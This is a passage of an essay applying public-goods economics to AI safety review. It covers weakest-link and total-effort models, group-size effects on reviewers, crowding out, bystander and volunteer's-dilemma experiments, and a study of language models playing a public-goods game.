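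When evaluators divide a large search, the result depends more on their total effort. If two evaluators take different halves of a long list of possible attacks, or search the whole range by independent methods, an hour from one can replace an hour from the other. The developer can then be expected to do much of the work, because it has the most at stake. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses an older term, "privileged group", for actors with enough resources and incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. The paper applies the term to powerful states, which might pay for AI safety in their own interest and benefit everyone else. A large developer could likewise review its model in its own interest and benefit the firms that use it.

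A total-effort model, which counts every reviewer's hour equally, fails when the hours aren't interchangeable. Suppose a model has 50 flaws that help hackers and 50 that help people make biological weapons. If hacking specialists have found 45 of the first group and nobody has looked for the second, more hacking specialists can find at most five more flaws, while biologists could find up to 50. An outsider's hour with the public product also can't replace an insider's hour with the company's internal records.

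The answer also depends on the goal of the review. If the goal is to find as many flaws as possible, the two specialists' findings add up. But if any serious flaw could cause a disaster, the model is only about as safe as its least examined part. The same division of work is then more like a weakest-link problem, where an evaluator that covers its own half thoroughly achieves little unless someone covers the other half.

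Some parts of a review depend on one another. The developer can repair a flaw only after someone finds it, and an outside tester's discovery protects people only after that repair. A developer also makes each hour of outside testing more productive when it supplies a version of the model without safeguards, as OpenAI did for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Preparing that version complements the testers' effort, even if the developer's own tests substitute for theirs.

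**Each developer checking its own dangerous model** is the usual example of a weakest link in AI. The example fits best when someone is looking for the weakest model. Suppose two developers' models both contain instructions for making a pathogen, and a malicious user can try either one. They will use whichever is easier to trick, so one developer's excellent safeguards give little protection if the other's are poor.

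Accidents are different because, if two models could each cause a disaster independently, avoiding one requires both models to be safe. The probability of that is the product of each model's probability of being safe. If the first model has a 90% chance of being safe and the second has a 60% chance, the chance that both are safe is 54%. Raising the lower figure by 10 points adds 9 points to the total, while raising the higher one by 10 points adds 6. This is a "weaker link" case, since improving the less safe model helps more but improving the other still helps.

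When the risks are small, even that difference almost vanishes. If a developer cuts its model's risk from 2% to 1%, the total risk falls by 0.99 percentage points if the other model's risk is 1%, and by 0.95 if it is 5%. A competitor's carelessness therefore doesn't excuse a developer from checking its own model, unless the two models would cause the same disaster or someone will pick out the less safe one.

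Brooks used the island example to raise another objection to weakest-link reasoning. Suppose two people each own half of a square island, so that each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. If one might leave his coast undefended, the more cautious owner can also build a dyke along the boundary between the properties. He then needs three sides of dyke instead of two, but stays dry whatever his neighbour does. If the neighbour also protects his own coast, the island has five sides of dyke where four would have been enough. A weakest link may therefore lead to expensive private protection instead of shared danger.

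A bank that doesn't trust a developer's checks can likewise put its own filters between the model and its customers' records. The filters would protect the bank against leaks, but not the hospital group, and would repeat work the developer could have done once for everyone. If the harm is a pathogen, the bank's customers have no comparable protection. The weakest-link description is therefore more accurate for dangers that reach everyone than for those that mainly affect a model's own users.

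### How risks combine

AI Impacts (2016) made an early attempt to classify AI safety using the economist Scott Barrett's categories for problems between countries. These include versions of Hirshleifer's three cases, along with "mutual restraint", which requires countries not to do something, and "coordination", which requires them all to do the same thing. AI Impacts put the technical problem of making a superhuman AI safe under "single best effort", Barrett's name for best shot. It expected at least one country to find a serious attempt worthwhile on its own, provided there was no race to build such an AI first. It put the danger of one country keeping the benefits for itself under mutual restraint, which is harder to achieve.

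That analysis assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, but companies have led it instead. The best-shot model fits the discovery of a safety method, since one laboratory's solution could serve all the others. It fits the use of the method less well, because every developer still has to apply it to its own models. The laboratory also has to share its solution. Blomquist and colleagues note that governments and companies have a reason to keep some safety research secret, because it also makes AI more capable.

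Restraint doesn't have a fixed place among the three cases either. Its place depends on whether two parties' risks add up. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows this with a game in which two parties each decide whether to start a process where AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. A party that starts one gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to each party. If both start one, each faces expected damage of 2r if the risks add up, but only r if they don't, for example because such processes are either always catastrophic or always harmless, whoever starts them.

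| Damage r | Risks add up | Risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Both go ahead and lose 1/2 each | Both go ahead and gain 1/4 each |
| 3/2 | Neither goes ahead | Either both go ahead and lose 1/2 each, or neither does |

The top left cell is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each party gains by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. With the same r but risks that don't add up, going ahead is better for both. With r at 3/2 and risks that add up, a party that goes ahead does itself more harm than good, so it should abstain. With r at 3/2 and risks that don't add up, there are two equilibria. A party should abstain if it expects the other to abstain, and go ahead if it expects the other to go ahead, since the damage will happen anyway and it may as well have the benefit.

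Abstaining is a kind of effort because the party gives up a benefit of 1. When the risks add up, each party that abstains prevents damage of r whatever the other does. When they don't add up, nobody is safer unless both abstain, which makes this a weakest-link problem. Conitzer compares this second case to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one lights them, the other is no safer for going without. He adds that tenants could move out, whereas people cannot escape a dangerous AI by leaving the planet.

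Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions, and he doubts that anyone yet understands the risks well enough to put a number on r. His game is also much simpler than the real decision, which involves more than one choice and more than two parties. It still helps in examining a common argument for going ahead, that a competitor will do it anyway. If the risks add up, a company that abstains prevents the harm its own system would have caused, whatever the competitor does. The company might still decide that this isn't worth the lost benefit, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't claim that its restraint would make no difference.

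## What happens to each reviewer's effort, and to the total, as the group grows?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that as a group grows, it falls further short of the best amount of a public good and also provides less of it in absolute terms. If the second claim held for safety review, forty reviewers could find fewer flaws than four. Chamberlin's *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974) separated the two claims and disputed the second.

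*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) gives two reasons for expecting more free-riding in larger groups. One member's idleness makes less difference to the result, and if the members must divide the benefit, each gets a smaller share. The second reason doesn't apply to a repaired flaw, because the repair protects every customer in full.

The effect of group size also depends on cost. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argues that larger groups act less often if the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. If the cost hardly changes, larger groups should do better, because they have more resources and are more likely to include someone with both a strong interest and the means to act. Correcting a shared AI model costs about the same whether two firms use it or two thousand, and one of the two thousand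 may have enough at stake to pay for the whole search for flaws.

### Equal and unequal stakes

Varian extended his two-party model to larger groups. Suppose several firms use the same AI model, each values finding the flaw at 10, and each unit of effort costs 1. As before, the chance of missing the flaw is e^(−F), where F is the firms' total effort. Each firm gains from adding effort until the total reaches ln 10, or about 2.3 units, regardless of which firms supplied it. The total is therefore the same for one firm as for ten.

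| Firms | Average effort per firm | Chance of finding the flaw | Best chance for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 90% | 99% |

The optimal total rises because one repair now protects more firms. In this example, Olson is right about the shortfall but wrong about the absolute amount. After paying for the search, the ten firms keep a combined 87.7, compared with 94.4 at the optimum, so they lose about 7%, whereas two firms lose about 2%.

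When the firms differ, the one with the highest ratio of value to cost determines the total, so a newcomer changes the total only if its ratio is higher. In the weakest-link case, where security depends on the least thorough check, the firm with the lowest ratio determines the level of security, so a newcomer can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose each firm is equally likely to have a ratio of 5, which would make it stop at an 80% chance of success, or of 20, which would take it to 95%. Under total effort, the average chance of success rises from 87.5% with one firm to 91.3% with two and 94.5% with five. Under weakest link, it falls from 87.5% with one firm to 83.8% with two and 80.5% with five, even if the firms always settle on the best equilibrium. Varian concluded that adding members makes systems more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

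Under total effort, a larger group does better only because it might include someone who cares more or finds searching easier. One such recruit would help as much as a large group. If the developer already has the highest ratio, adding outsiders would not raise coverage at all in this model.

### How the cost of care changes the result

That conclusion depends on each unit of effort costing the same. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, allowed for other costs in a short formal model, written to support an argument that extra guards can make a system less reliable. Each of n reviewers chooses its own miss probability, m. If there is an error and everybody misses it, the system fails and every reviewer pays the same penalty. When all choose the same m, each one's expected loss is

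(error chance) × m^n × (penalty) + c(m)

where c(m) is the cost of keeping a miss probability down to m. Each reviewer tries to make this loss as small as possible, but it controls only one of the n factors in m^n and takes the others as given. Cheng assumed that a reviewer who does nothing pays nothing, that certainty is infinitely expensive, and that each further reduction in m costs more than the last.

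Let S stand for the error chance times the penalty. A small reduction in one reviewer's miss probability helps only if the other n − 1 reviewers all miss the error, so it saves S × m^(n−1) per unit of reduction. In equilibrium, this saving equals the marginal cost of the reduction:

S × m^(n−1) = −c′(m)

Here c′ is the slope of the cost curve, which is negative because a higher miss probability is cheaper. If n rises and m stays the same, the left side shrinks, and each reviewer has less reason to be careful. Cheng proved that m always rises with n. Multiplying both sides by m then gives

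S × m^n = −m × c′(m)

The left side is now S times the chance that everyone misses the error. Since m rises with n, failures become rarer only if the right side falls as m rises. This happens when a 1% increase in m reduces the marginal cost, −c′(m), by more than 1%.

The condition is easier to interpret in terms of effort. If a reviewer who supplies x units of effort has a miss probability of e^(−x), the right side of the last equation is the cost of one more unit of effort. Each reviewer supplies fewer units as the group grows. More reviewers therefore reduce failures if each additional unit costs a reviewer more than the last, because supplying fewer units then lowers the cost of the next one.

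Two cost functions show the difference. If every unit of effort costs k, then c = −k ln m, and the equilibrium condition becomes m^n = k/S. If the cost rises with the square of effort, then c = (k/2)(ln m)², and each unit costs more than the last. The table sets k in each case so that a single reviewer finds 90% of the flaws, so k/S is 0.1 in the constant-cost case.

| Reviewers | Constant cost: each misses | Constant cost: coverage | Rising cost: each misses | Rising cost: coverage |
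|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 32% | 90% | 25% | 94% |
| 4 | 56% | 90% | 44% | 96% |
| 10 | 79% | 90% | 67% | 98% |

With constant cost, free-riding cancels the whole benefit of adding reviewers, and Cheng's model gives the same answer as Varian's. With rising cost, each reviewer still does less as the group grows, but the total increases, though not to the level that would be best for the group. Four reviewers who each kept their miss probability at 10% would find 99.99% of the flaws, but that much effort would not be worthwhile. At the best level for the group, they would find 98.8%. When each chooses their own effort, they get about three quarters of the possible improvement over a single reviewer's 90%, but miss about three times as many flaws as they would at the best level.

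Coverage can also fall as the group grows under Cheng's assumptions, although the paper gives no numerical example. Suppose a reviewer's first units of effort cost the most, perhaps because it has to learn how the system works before it can test anything. This could be represented as c = k × [−ln m + 4(1 − m)], which makes the first unit up to five times as expensive as the last unit of a very thorough search. If a single reviewer again finds 90% of the flaws, two together find 80% and four together find 72%. Each reviewer has cut back so far that most of its cost comes from the expensive early units.

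That result assumes all reviewers behave alike. With the same costs, there is another equilibrium in which one reviewer works as hard as it would alone and the others do nothing, so coverage stays at 90% as the group grows.

In Cheng's model, every reviewer also bears the full penalty. Reviewers might instead divide a fixed penalty, for example if the public blamed the group for a disaster rather than any one member. With constant cost, coverage would then fall to 80% for two reviewers and 60% for four, and ten reviewers would not search. With cost rising as the square of effort, coverage would stay at 90% for any number of reviewers.

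This is close to a result that Esteban and Ray proved for groups competing over a prize. If individual costs rise at least as fast as the square of effort, larger groups are more likely to win even when the members have to divide the prize. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) extends the result to an ordinary public good with no competing groups, but with an exception. If taking part has even a small fixed cost, and one member's use of the good sufficiently reduces what is left for others, large groups fail to provide the good, as Olson predicted.

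### When a search is all or nothing

Now suppose cost is proportional to the probability of finding the flaw, so that c = k(1 − m). This falls outside Cheng's assumptions, because finding the flaw with certainty has a cost of only k, and equal reductions in m add equal cost. The formula describes a reviewer that chooses either to stay idle, with probability m, or to run a complete search that always finds the flaw.

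The result is the volunteer's dilemma, a game that Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, introduced. The task needs one volunteer. Everyone gets a benefit b if somebody acts, and anyone who acts pays c, which is less than b. In some equilibria, one person acts and the rest do not, but the players may have no way to agree on who it will be. If they all choose at random with the same probability, each must be indifferent between acting and staying idle. Acting makes a difference only if the other n − 1 people stay idle, so

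b × m^(n−1) = c

Each person therefore stays idle with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of acting, c, is a fifth of the benefit, b.

| Group size | Chance that each person acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
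| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |

The chance that nobody acts approaches 20% as the group grows, even though the average number of people who act is almost the same in a group of ten as in a group of two. The problem is that effort becomes more unevenly distributed, not that total effort falls. Sometimes four people do a job that needed one, and the job goes undone more often than in a smaller group. Each person's average gain is b − c at any group size, which is what they could guarantee by always acting. Diekmann thought there could be a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only if the players could communicate freely.

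The first example, where the bank and the hospital group each had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, works slightly differently because a search can fail. If all the firms using the model choose at random whether to search, the chance of finding the flaw is 64% with two firms, 54% with three, 49% with four and 43% with ten. The second firm helps by providing a backup, but with four or more, the firms would do better to name one firm to search alone, which would give a 50% chance.

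*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) applies the game to panels of experts who all want the best decision but find paying attention burdensome. Since failures don't generally become more common in large experimental groups, Guha assumes that some people always expect the worst of others and therefore always act. When the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit and a fifth of the members are of this kind, groups of five or more always succeed.

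In that model, the other members rely on these dependable people and may overestimate how many there are. If they expect one in five but the actual share is one in ten, the chance that nobody acts in a group of six is 40%, compared with 6% in the ordinary game. This danger disappears in groups of ten, but only because Guha treats a tenth of ten people as exactly one person. If each member independently had a one-in-ten chance of being dependable, a group of ten would have no dependable member about 35% of the time.

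### Reviewers with limited budgets

In Varian's model, one party cuts its effort by exactly as much as another adds. The replacement is no longer exact in *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), where each party divides a limited budget between the public good and its own spending. When the hospital group pays for some review, the bank gets the same protection for less money, which in effect makes it richer. It spends part of the saving on more review and keeps the rest. This income effect requires the public good to be a normal good, meaning one that people want more of as they become richer.

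Suppose each firm has a budget of 12, and its payoff is what it spends on itself multiplied by the total spent on review. A single firm spends 6 on review. Two firms spend 4 each (8 in total), five spend 2 each (10 in total), and eleven spend 1 each (11 in total). The total keeps rising but never goes above 12. The group would do best if every firm spent 6, which for eleven firms is a total of 66. Olson's claim about the absolute amount fails again, but the shortfall is much larger than in Varian's model.

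Income effects also help predict what happens when somebody else pays for review. Suppose a government institute adds review worth 3 to what the two firms provide. If the money comes from outside the firms, each firm cuts its own spending from 4 to 3, and the total rises from 8 to 9. If the government instead taxes each firm 1.5 to pay for it, each firm cuts its spending by 1.5 and the total stays at 8. Outside money crowds out more of the firms' spending in a larger group. With ten firms, an outside gift of 3 would raise the total by less than 0.3.

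For the same reason, moving money between contributors leaves the total unchanged as long as the same parties contribute before and after the transfer (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*). If one of the two firms gives the other 2, they have 14 and 10 and spend 6 and 2 on review, so the total is still 8. A larger transfer can change who contributes. If it leaves the firms with 20 and 4, the richer one spends 10 and the poorer one nothing, so the total rises to 10.

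In this example, a firm contributes only if its budget is larger than the total spent on review. A firm with 20 and a firm with 12 both contribute, spending 10.7 in total. If a second firm with 20 joins, the total rises to 13.3 and the firm with 12 stops contributing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that the fraction of people contributing falls towards zero as the group grows. Andreoni thought this was so unlike real charity that a realistic model would need to include other motives for giving.

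### Committees that have to reach a verdict

Coverage requires only one reviewer to find each flaw, but a correct reviewer can be outvoted on a panel that decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, studied voting in juries and showed that jurors have less reason to pay attention in a larger jury, so it may make worse decisions. The Condorcet jury theorem implies that larger juries are more accurate, but it assumes that jurors are as well informed in a large jury as in a small one.

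*A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Bag, Levine and Spencer, 2005) gives an example in which an attentive juror has a 75% chance of reaching the right view, and the burden of being attentive is a tenth of the value that juror places on a correct verdict. Inattentive jurors abstain, the majority decides, and a coin toss settles ties. Each juror chooses at random whether to be attentive, all with the same probability.

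If the jury also tosses a coin when nobody has paid attention, a single juror is right 75% of the time. Two jurors are right 71% of the time, and accuracy keeps falling as the jury grows to twelve. A second attentive juror adds nothing in this model, because two votes either agree or cancel out and leave the decision to the coin. Each juror therefore gains by paying attention only if the other does not, and sometimes neither pays attention.

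The best jury size depends on what happens when no juror listens. Mukhopadhaya treated a verdict reached that way as worthless, which gives jurors a stronger reason to listen. Accuracy in the example then peaks at about 78% with three jurors. Bag and colleagues also found equilibria in which some jurors never listen and the rest behave like a smaller jury. In those equilibria, accuracy stays the same as the jury grows.

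They added that, after subtracting the effort that attention takes, a single juror gives the best result in both versions of the example. But they assumed that a correct verdict is worth no more to society than to one juror. A decision to release a frontier model affects many more people than the panel that makes it, so extra attention could be worth the effort even if it improves accuracy only slightly.

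### Which assumptions fit AI review

Sandler (2015), in *Collective action*, reviewed fifty years of work on Olson's claims and concluded that their validity depends on whether people compete for the benefit, how their efforts combine, what they assume about one another's behaviour and how much they must give up to take part. These conditions don't all support the same prediction for AI review.

For most specialist evaluators, each extra hour of review is probably harder to spare than the last. Esteban and Ray point out that time becomes more valuable as people give up more of it, as does money if they can't borrow freely. For a small evaluator such as METR, another week on one model is a week less for other work. A volunteer who has already given up several evenings faces the same problem. Adding reviewers of this kind should increase coverage even if each does less. A large developer can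 buy more computing time at a steadier price, so the constant-cost case may better describe some of its automated testing.

But outside reviewers also have to negotiate access, learn how the developer's systems work and build suitable tests before they can find much. This setup work is especially important when time is short, as it was for SecureBio's tests of the Astra model. If several reviewers each do only the setup and a few obvious tests, together they can find less than one reviewer with enough time would. Setup work is therefore the most plausible reason for coverage to fall as reviewers join. The exception that Pecorino and Temimi found is less relevant, because repairing a flaw protects each customer without leaving less protection for the others. It could matter for credit or prize money, which reviewers have to divide.

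Reviewers' stakes also differ greatly. In the models, every reviewer benefits from the repair, so each added reviewer is another party that values success. An outside evaluator may have little to gain from a particular repair and work mainly for a fee or because of its mission. A fixed fee gives it no reason to respond to what other reviewers do, but also no reason to search thoroughly. Some people also prefer to do a good deed themselves. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, argue that such people can explain the success of Wikipedia and Linux but are not enough when a task needs widespread participation. A few of them may therefore be enough to report an obvious flaw, but not to test a model in fifty languages.

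The volunteer's dilemma describes customers better than it describes specialists. Thousands of firms using the same model have no practical way to decide which of them should report a fault they can all see. The few dozen specialist organisations could agree to divide the work, so an equilibrium with one reviewer per task is more likely than one where each organisation decides at random whether to review.

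Confidentiality makes such agreements harder. It also weakens an assumption all these models share, that reviewers know roughly how much others are doing. A reviewer who doesn't know anyone else is working has no reason to hold back, which is good for coverage. But a reviewer who can't see what others are doing may also assume that a better-funded team has already run an expensive test when nobody has.

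## Do people in experiments contribute as the models predict?

The models assume that reviewers care only about their own payoffs and correctly anticipate what the others will do. Economists test both assumptions by paying people to play the games the models describe. The players are mostly students, and their task doesn't involve looking for flaws. But because the experimenter sets the payoffs, researchers can calculate exactly what a self-interested player would do, which nobody can do for a real reviewer.

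### Contributing to a common fund

In the standard public-goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a group account. The experimenter multiplies the group account by some number α and divides the result equally among all N players, including those who gave nothing. A player who starts with e tokens and contributes c finishes with

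(e − c) + α × (total contributions) ÷ N

Each contributed token therefore returns α ÷ N to the person who gave it, which economists call the marginal per capita return. In a group of four with α = 1.2, the return is 0.30. Giving a token leaves the giver 0.70 worse off and each of the other three 0.30 better off, so the group gains 0.20. As long as the return is below 1, a self-interested player contributes nothing, whatever the others do and however large the group is.

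When a group grows, the return on each contribution may fall. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied group size and return separately in groups of 4 and 10. The larger groups did worse when the return fell with size, but size by itself made no clear difference.

To test groups larger than ten, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran the game with 4, 10, 40 and 100 players. They held 87 sessions with 1,908 students from economics classes. Each player had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token kept was worth one cent. Most students made one decision every few days from a campus computer and earned up to three points on their course grade instead of money.

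When the return was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When it was 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Three groups of 40 playing for cash instead of grade points contributed even more, so the grade-point rewards do not explain the large groups' higher contributions.

One possible reason is that people contribute to encourage others to do the same. Someone who gives a token ends up better off than if nobody had given only when the others give enough in return. The table shows how much each of the others must give, on average, per token that person gives.

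| Group size | Return of 0.30 | Return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

In a group of four with the lower return, the other three must each nearly match a gift for the giver to break even. In a group of 100, almost any response is enough. Isaac and colleagues tested this idea by cutting the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, which raises the required response to 0.83 of the gift from each other member. Contributions then fell to about the level of the groups of four with a return of 0.30. But the idea doesn't explain why some people still contributed in the last round, when there was nobody left to encourage.

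Contributions usually decline as the game goes on, but players learning to free-ride doesn't fully explain the decline. Groups of ten that played 40 rounds went from contributing 57.5% of their tokens to 6.8%. A group that played 60 rounds went from 51% to 19.2%, even though its members had already taken part in three of these experiments. Contributions fell more slowly when more rounds remained.

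Individual contributions also vary widely around the average. In the last round, 37% and 39% of the students in two of the 100-person groups contributed nothing, while 15–20% contributed everything. Students who failed to log in counted as contributing nothing, and this happened 35–45% of the time in the later rounds of the 100-person games. Absence could therefore account for most of the apparent free-riding in those groups.

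Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, ran the game online with more than a thousand members of the German public, in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Larger groups again contributed somewhat more. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, cooperation falls as the number of players rises if the main payoffs stay the same.

Experiments in which the return falls are more relevant to AI review than those in which it stays constant, because a search is less likely to make a difference when others are searching too. Isaac and Walker's first experiment suggests that people respond to such a fall.

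Some contributors may have misunderstood the game. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni tried to separate confusion from kindness and found that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood free-riding and chose not to do it. Cooperation that comes from confusion is unlikely to last among organisations that review models professionally, because they have good reason to learn where their interests lie.

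### Crowding out

The standard game can't test crowding out, because a self-interested player contributes nothing to begin with. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, therefore designed a game in which such a player would contribute something. He put 108 economics students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens a round. If all three contributed 3 tokens, each earned 61 cents, and no player could earn more by changing only their own contribution. If all three contributed 6, each earned 109 cents, but a player who dropped to zero while the others stayed at 6 would have earned 210 cents.

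For some of the students, two of their seven tokens went to the group automatically as a tax, and they chose how many of the other five to add. Since the tax changed neither the payoffs nor the equilibrium, the theory predicts that voluntary contributions fall from 3 tokens to 1 and the total stays the same.

Untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed students contributed 3.35, including the tax. If the tax had not affected voluntary giving, the average would have risen by 2 tokens. It rose by only 0.57, so students cut their own contributions by 1.43 tokens for every 2 they paid in tax. This is 71.5% crowding out, compared with the predicted 100%.

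Part of the shortfall arises because taxed students couldn't contribute less than 2, while untaxed students contributed 0 or 1 about a sixth of the time. If every one of those untaxed choices had been a 2, the untaxed average would have been 3.03, so the floor alone could account for nearly half of the 0.57 shortfall. It can't account for all of it, because taxed students also contributed 4 or more 39% of the time, compared with 26% for untaxed students. Two further versions of the experiment, which changed how the payoff table looked, gave averages close to the taxed group's.

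Andreoni's explanation is that people enjoy giving but dislike being taken advantage of. The tax guarantees that everyone else puts in at least two tokens, so a generous player has less to fear. In the last round with the same partners, crowding out was closer to complete, at 84%.

Later experiments came closer to the theory. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment with two sizes of tax, a wider range of possible contributions and new partners every round. The results were consistent with complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, but not in the one most like Andreoni's experiment. In the laboratory, people offset between 70% and nearly all of a compulsory contribution.

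Studies of real charities find much less crowding out, with the estimates Andreoni cites running from 5% to 28%. He suggests that sympathy, peer pressure and commitment to a cause keep donors giving. The laboratory figures also apply only when the money comes from the contributors. If a government institute pays for review from other funds, the budget model in the previous section predicts incomplete crowding out even among purely self-interested firms.

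### When the lowest effort counts

The classic test of the weakest-link case is an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Players chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and each earned 20 cents times the lowest choice in the group, minus 10 cents times their own choice, plus 60 cents. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Both outcomes are equilibria, as are the five in between, and the theory doesn't predict which one people will reach.

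By the tenth round, the lowest choice in every group of 14 to 16 people was 1. Most pairs that stayed together reached 7.

The payoffs suggest that this happens because players doubt one another, even if they all want the best outcome. Compared with choosing 1, a player who chooses 7 gains 60 cents if everyone else also chooses 7, but loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. If people consider only those two choices, 7 is worth the risk only when there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it. A player in a pair therefore needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% confident in each of the 14 others, assuming they choose independently.

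Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about what the others will do, known as strategic uncertainty. Standard ways of choosing between equilibria do not explain it. Economists have since disputed how common such failures are in and outside the laboratory. But the contrast between pairs and large groups is a serious problem for the assumption, made in some of the earlier calculations, that a weakest-link group will settle on its best equilibrium.

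### Waiting for one volunteer

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that when everyone chooses at random, each person in a larger group is less likely to act, and it is more likely that nobody acts. Experiments mostly contradict the second prediction, which matters more for coverage.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12, with 20 repetitions. As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer.

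They explain this by adding "noise" to the theory. In the random equilibrium, acting and staying idle are equally good for each player, so a slight whim or mistake is enough to tip the decision. Suppose 5% of people would act on a whim regardless of the payoffs. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10% in a pair, 46% in a group of 12, and over 99% in a group of 100. A little unpredictability therefore makes large groups much more likely to produce a volunteer than the equilibrium implies. People also differed considerably in how often they volunteered.

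The best evidence for much larger groups comes from *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), in which 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia each decided once whether to volunteer. If anyone in the group volunteered, every member received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the random equilibrium predicts.

| Group size | Volunteering costs €5: predicted | €5: observed | Volunteering costs €8: predicted | €8: observed |
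|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

The prediction is accurate only for groups of three at the lower cost. Beyond 15 people, the share of volunteers does not keep falling, contrary to the prediction. Each of the two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so small differences between those rows mean little, but the gap between prediction and observation is very large.

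Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among groups of three, 67% had one when volunteering cost less and 41% when it cost more. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid 5 euros to volunteer, although one volunteer would have been enough. Even so, the group earned about 90% of what it would have earned with a single volunteer.

Letting people see whether anyone else has acted doesn't remove the problem in small groups. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and others in which groups of three had two minutes for any one member to make an investment that benefited them all. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those cases nobody acted until the last moment.

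### Bystanders

Psychologists came to the same question by studying emergencies. In 1964, newspapers reported that almost 40 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without calling the police. Researchers later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story had already prompted a long series of experiments.

In the best-known bystander experiment (Darley and Latané, 1968), students heard a person in another room apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

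Each group had only one real subject, and the experimenters controlled everyone else. As Kopányi-Peuker points out, the experiment therefore didn't measure how often a victim would get help, which can only be extrapolated from the individual figures. If listeners respond independently, the chance that at least one goes for help is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the well-known fall in individual helping would leave the victim's chance of getting help almost unchanged. Cheng's model gives the same pattern when every unit of effort costs the same.

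The assumption that bystanders decide independently is a strong one, because those who can see one another may take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and then none of them acts.

Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled decades of such studies with more than 7,000 participants. They confirmed that an individual is less likely to help when others are present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined security-camera recordings of 219 real public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine cases out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

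Unlike a street fight, which is obvious to the people already there, most flaws in an AI model are hard to recognise and take work to find. So the bystander results probably apply best to a fault that many users have already seen and that somebody needs to report.

### Language models as players

Developers increasingly use AI models as reviewers, so it would be useful to know whether models free-ride too. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public-goods game in groups of seven for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the multiplier was 1.6. Before contributing, the agents chose between a group with no sanctions and a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. Each agent earned 52 tokens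 a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

The design follows an earlier experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The table shows results for some of the models. Those marked "reasoning" work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
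| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium setting (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
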